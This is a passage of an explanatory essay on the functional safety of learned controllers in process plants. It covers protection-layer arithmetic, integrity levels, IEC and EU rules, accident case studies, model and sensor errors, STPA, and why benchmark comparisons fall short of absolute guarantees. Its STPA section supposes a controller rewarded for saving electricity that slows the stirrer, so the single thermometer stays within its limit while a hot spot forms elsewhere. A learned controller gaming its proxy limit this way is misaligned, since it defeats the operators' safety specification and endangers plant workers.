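Suppose the old PID loop lets the tank reach the trip point once every ten years on average, and the trip fails once in 100 demands. The tank then bursts once in 1,000 years on average. If a learned controller makes a better product but runs the tank hotter, so that the tank reaches the trip point once a year, the tank bursts once in 100 years, even though the trip is unchanged.

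A real analysis multiplies in every other layer that could stop the accident. Suppose the tank also has an alarm with its own thermometer, and the operator fails to respond correctly one time in ten, which is HSE's usual assumption. With 0.1 controller failures a year, the trip then faces 0.01 demands a year. To meet the target of one burst in 20,000 years, it may fail on at most

(1/20,000) / 0.01 = 0.005

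of those demands.

The learned controller raises failures to one a year and demands on the trip to 0.1 a year. With the same trip, the tank bursts once in 2,000 years, ten times as often as the owner accepts. The owner can reduce the controller's failures, add another layer, or buy a trip that fails on at most 0.0005 of demands.

A layer counts in this multiplication only if it works independently of the failure that started the accident and of the other layers. An alarm that reads the controller's own thermometer does not count if the accident started with that thermometer failing. A second trip that opens the same emergency valve as the first does nothing if that valve is stuck.

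### Safety functions and integrity levels

Engineers write the result of the analysis as a requirement on a safety function. For the tank, the function is to stop the feed and open the emergency cooling when the temperature reaches 10. The requirement also sets the permitted failure probability and the time allowed for the action. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) divides the equipment for such a function into sensors, a logic solver and final elements such as valves. The function fails if any of the three fails, so when their failure probabilities are small, the engineer adds them to estimate the failure probability of the function.

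Regular tests determine much of the total. Suppose the emergency valve develops a hidden fault 0.007 times a year and technicians test it once a year. A fault that appears at a random moment stays hidden for half a year on average, so the valve's average probability of failing on demand is

0.007 × 1/2 = 0.0035

Adding 0.001 for the sensor and 0.0002 for the logic brings the total to 0.0047, just within the permitted 0.005. Testing the valve every two years instead would raise it to 0.0082, above the limit.

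IEC 61508 groups these requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level covers a range of probabilities of dangerous failure per demand for functions that have to act no more than once a year, and a range of hourly dangerous failure rates for functions that act more often or continuously.

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of failure when needed | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
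|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The tank's trip needs SIL 2 under the old loop, where its limit is 0.005, but SIL 3 under the learned controller, where the limit falls to 0.0005. The existing sensor's failure probability alone is twice the new limit, so the owner would need more than one sensor and probably a second valve. A cost comparison of the two controllers should include this extra equipment.

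Other industries have their own safety levels. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives hourly failure rates of about 10⁻⁸ for SIL 4 and 10⁻⁹ for the strictest level of aircraft software.

The two columns exist because the simple product of demand rate and failure probability breaks down when demands are frequent. Let λ be the rate at which hidden faults appear in the trip, T the time between tests and D the demand rate. A fault leads to an accident only if a demand arrives before the next test, which gives

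accident frequency = λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT))/(DT)]

With λ = 0.02 a year and a test every year, the trip fails on 1% of demands. At 0.1 demands a year, the full formula gives one accident in about 1,030 years, almost the same as the simple product. At one demand a year it gives one in 136 years, so the earlier figure of 100 was somewhat pessimistic. At one demand a week, the simple product gives an accident every two years, while the full formula gives one in 51 years. Accidents can't happen more often than the trip breaks, so an hourly failure rate is the right measure when demands are this frequent.

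A learned controller can also change how quickly the trip has to act. Suppose the emergency valve starts opening when the tank reaches 10 degrees and takes two minutes to open, with the disturbance at its worst. The temperature rises to 10.6 in that time if the old loop is giving full cooling, but to 13.2 if a learned controller has switched the cooling off. Ignoring the stopped feed, holding the temperature at 13.2 takes 1.8 units of emergency cooling, compared with 1.6 for the old loop. A trip designed for a complete loss of cooling already covers both cases, but one sized from the old loop's recorded excursions may not.

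### The limit on credit for an ordinary controller

IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, does not allow an owner to fit a cheaper, less reliable trip on the grounds that a learned controller is better than the old loop and should reach the trip point only once in a hundred years. When the failure of an ordinary control system could start an accident, the analyst may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, the same limit as in the older HSE guidance. Analysts usually round this limit from 0.088 to 0.1 failures a year, which is where the tank's demand rate came from.

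This limit still applies, because IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), the current set of all parts of IEC 61511, still includes the 2016 edition of Part 1 with its 2017 amendment.

The number is 10⁻⁵ per hour because that failure rate is the upper edge of SIL 1 for equipment in continuous use, according to the table of integrity levels. Anyone who claims a lower rate for a controller, including an ordinary PID loop, is claiming that it performs as a safety system and must specify, develop, test and maintain it as one.

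The rule may give good controllers less credit than they deserve. If a learned controller cut demands on the trip tenfold, the tank would be safer, but the calculation would not change. The owner may therefore pay for a stronger trip than the tank needs, but that trip will still provide enough protection if someone later retrains the controller badly.

The figure of 0.1 a year is only a limit on what an analyst may claim, not an estimate of how a learned controller performs, and a poor controller may do much worse. The owner should count demands after the change. If the true rate were 0.1 a year, the chance of two or more demands in the first year would be less than 1 in 200, so that many would be a strong reason to revise the analysis.

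IEC 61511 also limits the credit for protective functions that run inside the ordinary control system. An analyst may claim that such a layer reduces the accident frequency by a factor of at most ten, and when the control system's own failure starts the accident, only one layer of this kind may count. If the tank's filter and alarm both run in the control system, the analyst can then claim a factor of ten for only one of them, even though the filter has a mathematical proof. For more credit, the filter would need its own thermometer and computer, and engineers would have to develop it as a safety function. It would still not protect against a stuck cooling valve, because it acts through that valve.

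### Learned components in the standards

TR 5469 covers three uses of AI. A learned program may carry out part of a safety function, such as deciding when to trip the tank. AI may control equipment that conventional safety functions protect, which is the usual proposal for learned controllers in industry. Engineers may also use AI to help design safety functions. For example, Myklebust and colleagues suggest that an AI assistant could check a new hazard study against past ones and point out conflicting assumptions.

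They expect AI to enter the safety function itself only "in rare cases". Caution is reasonable because a trip acts in conditions that a well-run plant almost never reaches, so operating records contain few examples to train on. ISO/IEC warn that training on more and more observations can overweight common data at the expense of extreme but critical conditions. They add that a model that continues to learn gradually moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

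An integrity level covers mistakes in software as well as random hardware faults. A valve wears out at a rate that engineers can measure, whereas a mistake in a program produces the same wrong result every time the same conditions occur. IEC 61508 deals with such mistakes mainly by prescribing how to specify, write and check software. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, points out that AI developers use very different methods from those the safety standards recommend, so they need another kind of safety argument. Myklebust and colleagues recommend a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe.

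*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) takes a more statistical approach. A program that learns from samples will make some wrong decisions, so part of the allowance for dangerous failures has to cover the algorithm's errors. If the tank's trip used a network to interpret its sensors, the error rates of the network and the hardware would together have to fit within the 0.005. The paper also warns against simply counting errors, because they differ in importance. Wrongly tripping a cool tank ruins a batch, while failing to trip a hot one may destroy the vessel.

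TR 5469 classifies AI by how it is used and how far existing standards can deal with the technology. Of the six usage levels, A1 is for AI that makes automated decisions inside a safety function, and D is for AI that is outside the safety function and sufficiently separated to have no effect on it. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies this classification to a program that predicts where leaking hydrogen will spread. The paper puts the program at level D because it only informs the operators, while an independent emergency shutdown with conventional logic performs the safety function.

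A learned controller for the tank doesn't fit easily into level D of TR 5469 because, although it has no part in the trip, it affects how often the trip must act. Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but can still influence it indirectly. The controller probably belongs there unless the owner can show that the demand rate stays within the figure used in the analysis.

Engineers can develop and review class I technology fully with existing safety standards, but class II technology only in part. For class III, the existing techniques are not enough. The tank's two-unit network might qualify as class I, since an engineer can draw it as three straight lines and check it by hand. A large network trained by reinforcement learning almost certainly would not qualify as class I.

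The scope of the next edition of IEC 61508 depends on these classes. BSI, the British standards body, published the draft scope of the standard's first part for comment. The draft applies to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with the requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a separate specification for AI in functional safety. It includes no route for class III software. According to a note in the draft, integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, so a supplier could truthfully advertise a SIL 2 computer even if the network running on it has no integrity level.

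TR 5469, published in January 2024, sets no requirements. TS 22440, still a draft, is meant to supply them. According to the German standards body DIN's entry for the first part, *Artificial intelligence*, it will cover the same three uses and accompany the existing functional safety standards. The comment period for the third part, which gives examples (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), closed on 11 April 2026, and the hydrogen paper still described the specification as under development in October 2026.

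The third edition of IEC 61508 is closer to completion. IEC (2026) lists the first part as still in development, with voting to close on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the edition. If it is published before TS 22440, developers of class II software will not yet be able to apply it, because it covers their software only in combination with TS 22440. Until both are out, the 2010 edition is in force. Its software part mentions AI only as a technique for correcting faults, and advises against it for SIL 2 and above.

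In the meantime, a developer who wants to put a network inside a safety function has to argue from first principles that it is safe. IET notes that British enforcing authorities can accept such an argument where no recognised standard exists, and recommends a precautionary approach if the consequences could be severe. TR 5469 describes an architecture that limits how much the developer has to prove. A supervisory component compares the network's output with a safe range, restricts it if necessary, and can switch to a simple backup. Myklebust and colleagues propose adding a separate program that watches for changes in the input data, with a human as supervisor. The resulting design resembles the Simplex architecture and, like it, depends on a backup that can still recover the plant.

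### The EU's rules

European Union law also regulates machine learning more strictly inside a safety function than elsewhere. The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, lists the products that need an independent assessment before sale. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It does not include a learned controller that optimises a compressor and has a conventional shutdown system beside it.

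The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a network that keeps learning in service, but it may or may not cover one that engineers train once and then freeze, which is how most suppliers would deliver a network. The regulation also requires, among other things, that a control system with self-evolving behaviour not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. This is a constraint in the same sense as the tank's limit of 10 degrees.

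The AI Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes AI systems used as safety components in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight, among other duties. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law.

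The Act defines "safety component" more broadly than IEC 61508 defines "safety function". The definition adopted in 2024 includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which could cover the normal controller of a district heating network. But an explanatory recital describes the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect it and are not needed for it to function, which would exclude that controller. Having a separate shutdown system doesn't settle whether the controller is a safety component. A chemical reactor is not on the list of infrastructure, so its learned controller would normally become high-risk only through product law.

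### Buncefield and the independence assumption

A layer-of-protection analysis multiplies the failure probabilities of the layers, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. On 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at Buncefield, an oil depot north of London. The vapour exploded, injuring 43 people and causing a fire that burned for days. The tank had a gauge for normal control and a separate high-level switch to stop the filling, and neither worked.

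Britain's regulators described the failures in *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011). Shortly after three in the morning, the gauge stuck, so the control room saw a constant level while the tank continued to fill. The gauge's alarms did not sound because they relied on the same reading. The separate switch could not operate because its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, and nobody had fitted one. The people who installed and operated the switch did not understand that it needed the padlock. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped.

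The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, a rate of about 50 a year, and the switch's true probability of failure was 1. A risk estimate could still have given the two devices the same figures as the example tank's layers, with one control failure in ten years and one switch failure in a hundred demands, for one overflow in 1,000 years. The estimate for the controller would have been wrong by a factor of hundreds, although not every stuck gauge would have led to an overflow, since the tank also had to be filling towards the top.

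Functional-safety engineers can reply that Buncefield supports their method. The gauge and the switch shared no parts, and the stuck gauge did not disable the switch. A proof test that ended by confirming the switch was back in its working position would have found the fault. The gauge's fourteen failures in just over three months should have prompted someone to find the cause and revise the assumed demand rate. IEC 61511 requires companies to test safety functions and to compare actual demands with the assumptions in their analysis. After the accident, regulators and industry called for better maintenance and testing, and for automatic overfill protection fully separate from the tank gauges.

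This reply is convincing about the equipment, but it includes an admission that the layers were not fully independent. The same site managers were responsible for both devices, and the same contractor worked on both. If poor maintenance makes one layer unreliable, it probably makes the next one unreliable too.

Engineers allow for this with a common-cause factor, the share of failures that disable several devices at once. Suppose an owner fits two identical trips, each of which fails on 1% of demands. If they were independent, both would fail together on 0.01% of demands. If 5% of failures have a shared cause, the figure is

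0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0006

or 0.06%, about six times as high. With better trips that each fail on only 0.1% of demands, and the same 5% share, the pair would fail about fifty times as often as two independent trips, because shared causes would account for nearly all the joint failures. IEC has added requirements on common-cause failures to the second part of the new IEC 61508. The factor is hard to estimate for management failures, though, and no reasonable value would have predicted the missing padlock.

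A learned controller can introduce new shared causes of failure. Many learned controllers use every available measurement, so an engineer may be tempted to give them the trip's thermometer reading too. If that connection lets a fault in the control computer corrupt the trip's reading, one failure can both heat the tank and disable its protection. It is safer to send the signal only one way, from the safety system to the controller.

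Under the old loop, the trip acted about once in ten years, and each activation confirmed that it still worked. If a learned controller makes demands much rarer, a broken trip will stay hidden until the next scheduled test, and managers who have not seen a trip for years may be tempted to postpone that test. In the tank's calculation, the valve's probability of failure rises in proportion to the time between tests, so a good controller does not justify testing less often.

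## When the specification or the model is wrong

An absolute guarantee covers a plant only as described. The tank's filter relies on an equation and an assumed largest disturbance, its trip relies on an estimated number of demands, and both rely on a list of hazards. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) calls this dependence the fundamental limitation of any model-based safety analysis. It is also the main objection to absolute guarantees, because a single wrong number can make such a guarantee false.

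### A disturbance larger than the model allows

The tank's guarantee assumes that the disturbance w never exceeds 0.5. Suppose a new supplier delivers a warmer feed, so that w can reach 0.8. For a largest disturbance W, the safe set ends at 10(1.2 − W), so its edge moves from 7 degrees to 4. The old filter still lets the tank stay at 7 degrees, and from there the worst disturbance pushes it past 10 in the eighth minute, even with the cooling at full power throughout. The filter fails although its program and proof are correct, because the bound on w no longer holds.

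Ageing equipment can have the same effect. If scale on the cooling coil reduces the maximum cooling by a quarter, the safe set again ends at 4 degrees, even though w never exceeds 0.5.

A brief model error can be enough to take the tank past 10 degrees. One minute with w at 0.8 raises the tank from 7 degrees to 7.3. If w then returns to 0.5 and stays there, the tank still passes 10 degrees twenty-five minutes later, although the model has been correct for all of those minutes.

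A larger margin guards against such errors but shrinks the usable temperature range. An engineer who had assumed 0.8 from the start would have kept the tank at or below 4 degrees, and the warmer feed would have done no harm. The owner, however, would have lost three of the seven usable degrees in all the years before the supplier changed. An engineer who had assumed 1.2 could not have guaranteed that any temperature above the setpoint was safe.

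Tests of safety checks often leave out model error. In *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), large language model agents proposed operators' actions on a simulated reactor and distillation column. Without the agents, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. In one series of tests, the number fell to nine when an agent's actions went ahead unchecked, and to five when a simulation first predicted the effects of each action over 30 minutes. But the simulation was an exact copy of the plant, so the result probably overstates the method's benefit. A set of fixed rules also reduced the stops to five without any prediction.

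Engineers who work on real equipment have no exact model of it. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that chose settings for the cooling plants of a university and a commercial building. The program could guarantee the limits on its own settings by never sending a setting outside them. To stay within 24 limits on future sensor readings, it relied on neural networks that predicted those readings. Luo and colleagues found these limits impossible to guarantee, so they designed the program to respect them if the predictions were correct, and made manual adjustments where necessary.

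The program also allowed for doubt about its predictions. It used several networks and rejected an action unless

average prediction + α × spread of the predictions ≤ limit

where α sets the degree of caution. For the tank, suppose α is 2 and the networks predict an average peak of 9.2 degrees. If their spread is 0.2, the total is 9.6 and the program accepts the action. If the spread is 0.5, the total is 10.2 and the program rejects it. Networks tend to disagree in states unlike their training data, so the rule also serves as a monitor for unfamiliar states. It can fail when all the networks agree on the same wrong answer, which is a real danger if they all learned from records in which w never exceeded 0.5.

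### Learning the bound while the plant runs

Fisac and colleagues' program estimates the disturbance from the system's behaviour and becomes more cautious when the estimate looks wrong. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best guess and its uncertainty. From this, the program calculates a range that should contain the disturbance with 95% probability at each state. It computes the safe set for that range and lets the learned controller act freely inside the set.

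Between these computations, the program uses each new measurement to update the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within the assumed range. If this probability falls below a threshold, the safe controller takes over, even if the system is well inside the computed safe set.

In tests of the method, small quadrotor helicopters were learning to follow a changing target height without hitting the floor or ceiling. In one flight, the program began with a cautious range of disturbances and replaced it after 10 seconds of data. That was too little data, and the new safe set was too large. The vehicle then met disturbances near the edge of the assumed range, and the safe controller kept it away from the ground. A third safe set, based on 20 seconds of data, was between the first two in size, and the vehicle could follow its target again.

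In another flight, the researchers switched on a fan that the model did not include. Without the running check, the quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly, even though it had its safe controller. With the check, the program detected the mismatch near the floor and kept the quadrotor out of that region for the rest of the flight.

This is good evidence that the check can protect a system whose model is wrong, but the model in these tests had only two state variables, height and vertical speed. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that both the safe-set calculation and the Gaussian process scale poorly to systems with many variables. To keep the check fast enough, they also used a version that guarantees safety only locally. The safe controller will probably move the vehicle in a safer direction at first, but this version does not guarantee a safe path all the way out.

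The fan's position also helped, because its effect grew as the quadrotor descended and the first wrong predictions came while the vehicle still had room to retreat. In a tank, a disturbance may appear without such early warning. If w first reaches 0.8 when the tank is at 2.5 degrees, the temperature a minute later is at most 3.55, even with the cooling off, and full cooling can then keep it below 4. If the same disturbance first appears at 6 degrees and persists, the temperature passes 10 in the twelfth minute, even with full cooling from the start. An engineer who wants to run the tank hotter should therefore raise the temperature in small steps and check the disturbance at each one.

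Small steps do not help with rare disturbances. If a very warm feed arrives once a year on average, there is a 78% chance that three months of records include none. A program that learned its bound from those records could settle on 0.5 and let the tank run at 7 degrees.

Zhou's dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2022), addresses the problem of scale by estimating the safe region from a simplified model with fewer variables, then correcting the estimate using the real system's behaviour. The test tasks include controlling a humanoid robot, which has far more variables than a quadrotor's vertical flight. The corrections count both safe and unsafe outcomes in each part of the simplified model, so the method learns partly from failures. This makes it unsuitable for a reactor that can burst, though it is acceptable for a robot that can get up after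 a fall.

### A sensor that drifts

All these methods assume the measurements are roughly right. Suppose the tank's thermometer drifts until it reads one degree low. The filter keeps the reading at or below 7 degrees, so the liquid can be at 8, where even full cooling can't guarantee that it stays within the limit.

Calculating the disturbance every minute from the tank's equation hardly helps. If the thermometer reads low by b degrees and b changes slowly, the calculated disturbance is approximately

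w + 0.1b

An error of one degree therefore changes the result by only 0.1, which is easy to miss when w normally varies between −0.5 and 0.5. A sudden one-degree error is much easier to find because the calculated disturbance drops by one degree in the minute it occurs.

A trial at RISE, a Swedish research institute, produced this kind of failure in a simulated sawmill. The trade magazine Elektroniktidningen reports that AI agents monitored a timber kiln, diagnosed faults and could request actions within set limits. When a humidity sensor gradually became inaccurate, none of the agents identified the fault. The false readings led to damaged timber, but no alarm went off.

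Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, said that an agent's tools limit how well it can perform, through the information they provide, and how much harm it can do, through the actions they allow. RISE is therefore developing ways to label industrial data with what each sensor measures, its location, its unit and its plausible values. A reading of 50 degrees, for example, may be normal in a kiln but indicate a serious fault in a cooling system. These labels should help with implausible readings, but a slow drift can stay within the plausible range for a long time.

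The trial shows that a drifting sensor can cause current agents to fail. Elektroniktidningen does not report how many agents or runs there were, so the trial does not show how often this happens. The trial is part of OTTO, a project funded by Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova. The project runs until April 2029 and includes pilots in real industrial settings, according to Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026).

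Comparing several instruments is a more direct way to find a bad sensor. Vyas and Mercangöz used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that learns from normal operation which measurements rise and fall together. It produces one number for how far the plant has moved from its usual state and another for how much the latest readings depart from the usual relationships between measurements. When they added an error to the reactor's pressure reading, the second number showed a fault within a minute. The first changed substantially only later, after the pressure controller had acted on the false reading.

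The monitor took longer to find a gradual fault, needing 8.5 minutes to confirm that a hydrogen valve was losing capacity. In that time, a tank held at 7 degrees would have passed 10 degrees if w had risen to 0.8. An engineer should therefore check that the monitor can detect a fault in less time than the plant takes to get from its normal operating point to its limit.

Identifying the fault was harder than detecting it. Across the 20 scenarios, three diagnostic methods ranked a real fault first in 14, 15 and 18 cases, and each always ranked one in its top three. But the methods could select only from a catalogue of known faults, so they would have misidentified any fault outside it.

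### Hazards missing from the list

On 19 December 2007, a reactor exploded at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, killing four people and injuring 32. Like the tank, the reactor held a liquid that gave off heat as it reacted and needed constant cooling. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's report, *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), lists the recognition of reactive hazards among its key issues.

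The company was making its 175th batch of a petrol additive when operators reported a cooling problem. About ten minutes later, the reactor burst. According to EHS Today's *CSB: Inadequate Reactor Cooling System Likely Culprit in T2 Explosion*, tests of the recipe revealed a second heat-producing reaction that began above 390°F (199°C), only slightly hotter than normal production. CSB found that the company had not recognised the danger of a runaway reaction, despite several near-misses in earlier production.

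A similar reaction in the tank would make its equation badly wrong at high temperatures. Suppose a second reaction raises the self-heating factor from 1.1 to 1.3 above 8.5 degrees. For a tank at 9 degrees with full cooling and no disturbance, the old equation predicts 8.7 degrees a minute later. The tank would instead reach 10.5 degrees, and 12.45 a minute after that if nothing else intervened. The trip at 10 degrees would have to stop a much faster rise than its designers expected. The filter could still prevent the accident by keeping the tank below 7 degrees, but only because someone had set a low enough limit to guard against another hazard.

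Independent protective equipment can also depend on an incomplete list of hazards. A relief valve opens whatever caused the pressure to rise, but engineers size it for particular reactions. In November 2024, a runaway reaction at a caramel-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, killed two workers. Processing Magazine's *Chemical Safety Board finds runaway reaction caused Louisville reactor explosion* reports that a sugar ingredient decomposed uncontrollably and that the pressure relief was inadequate. Insurance Journal's *Kentucky Food-Color Plant Was ‘Catastrophe Waiting to Happen,’ CSB Says* (2026) reports that Steve Owens, chairman of the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), said the relief system was not designed for such a reaction and the company had not recognised that one could occur. CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) lists the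 understanding of reaction hazards and safe operating limits among the safety issues.

In both cases, the company lacked knowledge of its own chemistry. Neither a better controller nor checking its actions against written rules would have supplied that knowledge. Vyas and Mercangöz note that their rule-based checks establish that an action complies with a policy, but not that the policy is correct.

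Sometimes the specification lists the hazard but sets the limit on a proxy, a quantity that is easier to measure than the one that matters. The tank's thermometer measures the liquid at one point, which is a good proxy for the whole tank as long as the stirrer runs at full speed. A learned controller that also sets the stirrer speed and is rewarded for saving electricity may slow the stirrer down. The liquid around the thermometer could then stay at 6 degrees while a hot spot elsewhere reaches 11. The controller would be within its limit, but by slowing the stirrer it would have made the thermometer reading a worse proxy. An ordinary PID loop that sets only the cooling could not cause this problem, because it does not control the stirrer.

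The kiln trial probably involved a proxy too. The timber was damaged without an alarm, presumably because the alarms depended on instrument readings and not on the condition of the wood. Luo and colleagues had a related difficulty with their cooling plants, where small violations of the limits on readings were acceptable but a specific penalty for each was very hard to elicit. A limit on a reading can therefore be a rough substitute for a preference that nobody has managed to quantify.

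### Looking for unsafe control actions

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) partly to find hazards that involve no broken part. STPA starts from the losses the owner wants to prevent, whereas a HAZOP starts from deviations in the flow, temperature or pressure of the process. Analysts using STPA then map which controllers give which commands and what feedback they receive. For each command, they identify when harm could result from withholding it, giving it, giving it at the wrong time, or applying it for the wrong length of time. They then look for reasons the controller might do so.

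The table applies this to the tank's cooling.

| Unsafe control action | Possible reason |
|---|---|
| The controller gives too little cooling at 7.5 degrees | The thermometer reads one degree low |
| The controller opens the valve suddenly on a hot lining and cracks it | The specification limits temperature but not how fast the valve opens |
| The controller starts full cooling too late | The feed is warmer than the model allows |
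| The controller stops cooling too soon | It treats a cool spot near the thermometer as the temperature of the whole tank |

Only the low reading involves a failed component. In the other cases, every part can work as designed. This makes STPA well suited to learned controllers, whose mistakes usually come from their training or the information they receive, not from broken hardware.

Leveson and John Thomas claim in their 2018 handbook that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found all the causes of accidents that those methods found, and many more. They are STPA's leading advocates, so they may not be the most neutral judges of it. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues found less difference when they compared STPA with an older method, which starts from failures of individual parts, on a collision-avoidance system for cars. The older method found more component failures, while STPA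 found more software errors. An engineer could reasonably use both, but none of these comparisons shows that plants analysed with STPA have fewer accidents.

STPA also depends on what the analysts know. At T2, it would have led them to consider a loss of cooling, but they would not have known how severe the result could be unless someone had tested the chemicals above the normal temperature.

### Copying the old controller

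A learned controller might avoid these problems by imitating the trusted controller, which may protect against hazards nobody wrote down. The tank's old loop, u = 0.3x, is a good example. While w stays at or below 0.5, a tank that starts at or below 2.5 degrees stays there. If w rises to 0.8, the next temperature is at most

0.8x + 0.8

so the tank climbs towards 4 degrees but never passes it. The old loop therefore withstands the warmer feed, whereas a tank that the filter allows to run at 7 degrees does not. Nobody specified this protection. It exists because the loop keeps the tank much cooler than the written limit requires.

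A controller trained to imitate the loop's logs may not provide the same protection. If w has never exceeded 0.5, the logs contain temperatures only up to 2.5 degrees and cooling only up to 0.75. The warmer feed pushes the tank above 2.5 degrees, where the learned controller has no examples to copy. If it keeps applying 0.75, the highest value in its data, and w stays at 0.8, the tank passes 10 degrees in the fourteenth minute. The old loop would have held it at 4. Comparing the two controllers on the recorded data could not have revealed this difference, because they behave identically there.

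Keeping the old loop available solves this part of the problem, because its rule gives an action at any temperature and a monitor can switch to it whenever the tank leaves the range in the logs. Similarly, SPIBB copies the old policy's probabilities wherever records are scarce. But if human operators ran the plant by judgement, there is no such rule, only a record of what they did in the conditions they met.

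Even the original loop protects the tank only up to a certain value of w. If w rises to 0.9 and stays there, a tank that starts at 2.5 degrees passes 10 degrees in the twenty-seventh minute, because the loop applies too little cooling at first. Full cooling from the start would have held the tank below 3 degrees. An engineer cannot learn from records of years in which w never exceeded 0.5 that the loop withstands 0.8 but fails at 0.9. Finding that out requires either a model of the tank or a risky experiment.

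## Why a benchmark comparison is weaker than an absolute guarantee

A learned controller that copied the tank's old loop perfectly would be no worse than that loop, but both would let the temperature pass 10 degrees if the disturbance w stayed at 0.9. Whether that is good enough depends on how often w reaches 0.9, which comparing the two controllers doesn't show.

An argument from a comparison to a guarantee needs two premises:

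1. The new controller causes a given accident no more often than the old one.
2. The old controller causes that accident at most L times a year.

If the old controller causes an accident at most L times a year, and the new controller causes it no more often than the old one, then the new controller also causes it at most L times a year. The comparison alone puts no limit on the accident rate. For example, if a tank bursts every ten years under the old controller, a new controller under which it bursts every eleven years passes the comparison.

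The limit L is an absolute claim and needs as much evidence as any other. Owners often leave the limit unstated because the old controller has run for years and no longer worries anyone.

The two premises must also concern the same accident under the same conditions. Suppose an owner knows how rarely the tank burst under the old loop, and tests show that the learned controller exceeds 10 degrees less often. The owner can't conclude that bursts will stay as rare, because the learned controller may go much further past 10 degrees when it does exceed the limit.

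### Averages and ratios

Suppose the old controller causes ten minor upsets a year, each costing one unit, and no ruptures. The new controller causes no upsets but ruptures the vessel once in 1,000 years, at a cost of 5,000 units. Its average cost is 5 units a year instead of 10, so it passes any test that compares the two controllers' average costs, including the one in safe policy improvement. But if the owner's target is at most one rupture in 10,000 years, the new controller ruptures the vessel ten times too often.

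Raising the penalty for a rupture does not solve the problem, because the permitted rupture rate still depends on how many minor upsets the old controller caused. The penalty only sets how many upsets count as much as one rupture. At 100,000 units per rupture, the new controller would incur 100 units a year and fail the comparison. But a controller that eliminates ten upsets a year could cause one rupture in 10,000 years and still break even, which happens to match the target. If the old controller had caused forty upsets a year, a replacement that eliminated them all could break even with one rupture in 2,500 years.

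A ratio can hide how much danger remains. Qin, Sun and Fan (2022), in *SABLAS*, trained controllers for simulated drones and ships that had to avoid collisions. They define the absolute safety rate α as the share of time a vehicle spends outside a set of dangerous states. The relative safety rate of one controller against another is

β = (α₁ − α₂)/(1 − α₂)

This is the share of the second controller's dangerous time that the first one eliminates. It is 0 if the first controller is no improvement, 1 if it removes all the danger, and negative if it makes things worse.

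Controllers with the same benchmark score can leave a plant in danger for very different lengths of time. If the old controller keeps the plant out of danger 99% of the time and the new one 99.9%, the new one scores 0.9 because it removes 90% of the dangerous time. In a plant that runs all year, almost nine hours of danger would remain. Improvements from 90% to 99% and from 99.99% to 99.999% also score 0.9, but the first leaves about 88 hours of danger and the second about five minutes.

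The ratio suits its original purpose of comparing learning methods on tasks of different difficulty. The benchmark in those tests was a controller that steers towards its goal and ignores safety. The new method scored close to 1, but no plant operator would accept that benchmark as a trusted controller.

The formula is also undefined for the benchmark an owner would most like to use, an old controller that has never been in danger, because α₂ is then 1 and the formula divides by zero. Only a score of exactly 1 has an absolute meaning. It means that the new controller spent no time in danger during the test runs, however the old one behaved, but it doesn't cover any other runs. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions behind their safety certificate may occasionally fail in new situations.

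### What the old record includes

An old controller's record also reflects the work of the people and equipment around it. Suppose the old loop lets the tank drift towards 10 degrees once a year, and operators who know how it drifts correct nine drifts out of ten by hand. The tank then passes 10 degrees once in ten years. If a learned controller also drifts once a year, but its drifts look unfamiliar and the operators catch only half of them, the tank passes 10 degrees every two years, five times as often.

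An interlock that prevents the cooling valve from closing on a hot tank may also have masked a fault in the old loop for years. If a contractor removes the interlock along with the loop, the new controller lacks a protection the old one always had. A fair comparison therefore includes the operators and equipment that each controller has in practice. Counting how often people or interlocks had to intervene also helps.

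The conditions may differ too, because cautious operators are likely to try a new controller first when the plant is easy to run. The table gives an invented record for the tank, where a warm feed is harder to handle than a cool one.

| Feed | Old loop: batches with an excursion | Learned controller: batches with an excursion |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 30 of 600 (5%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |
| Cool | 4 of 400 (1%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
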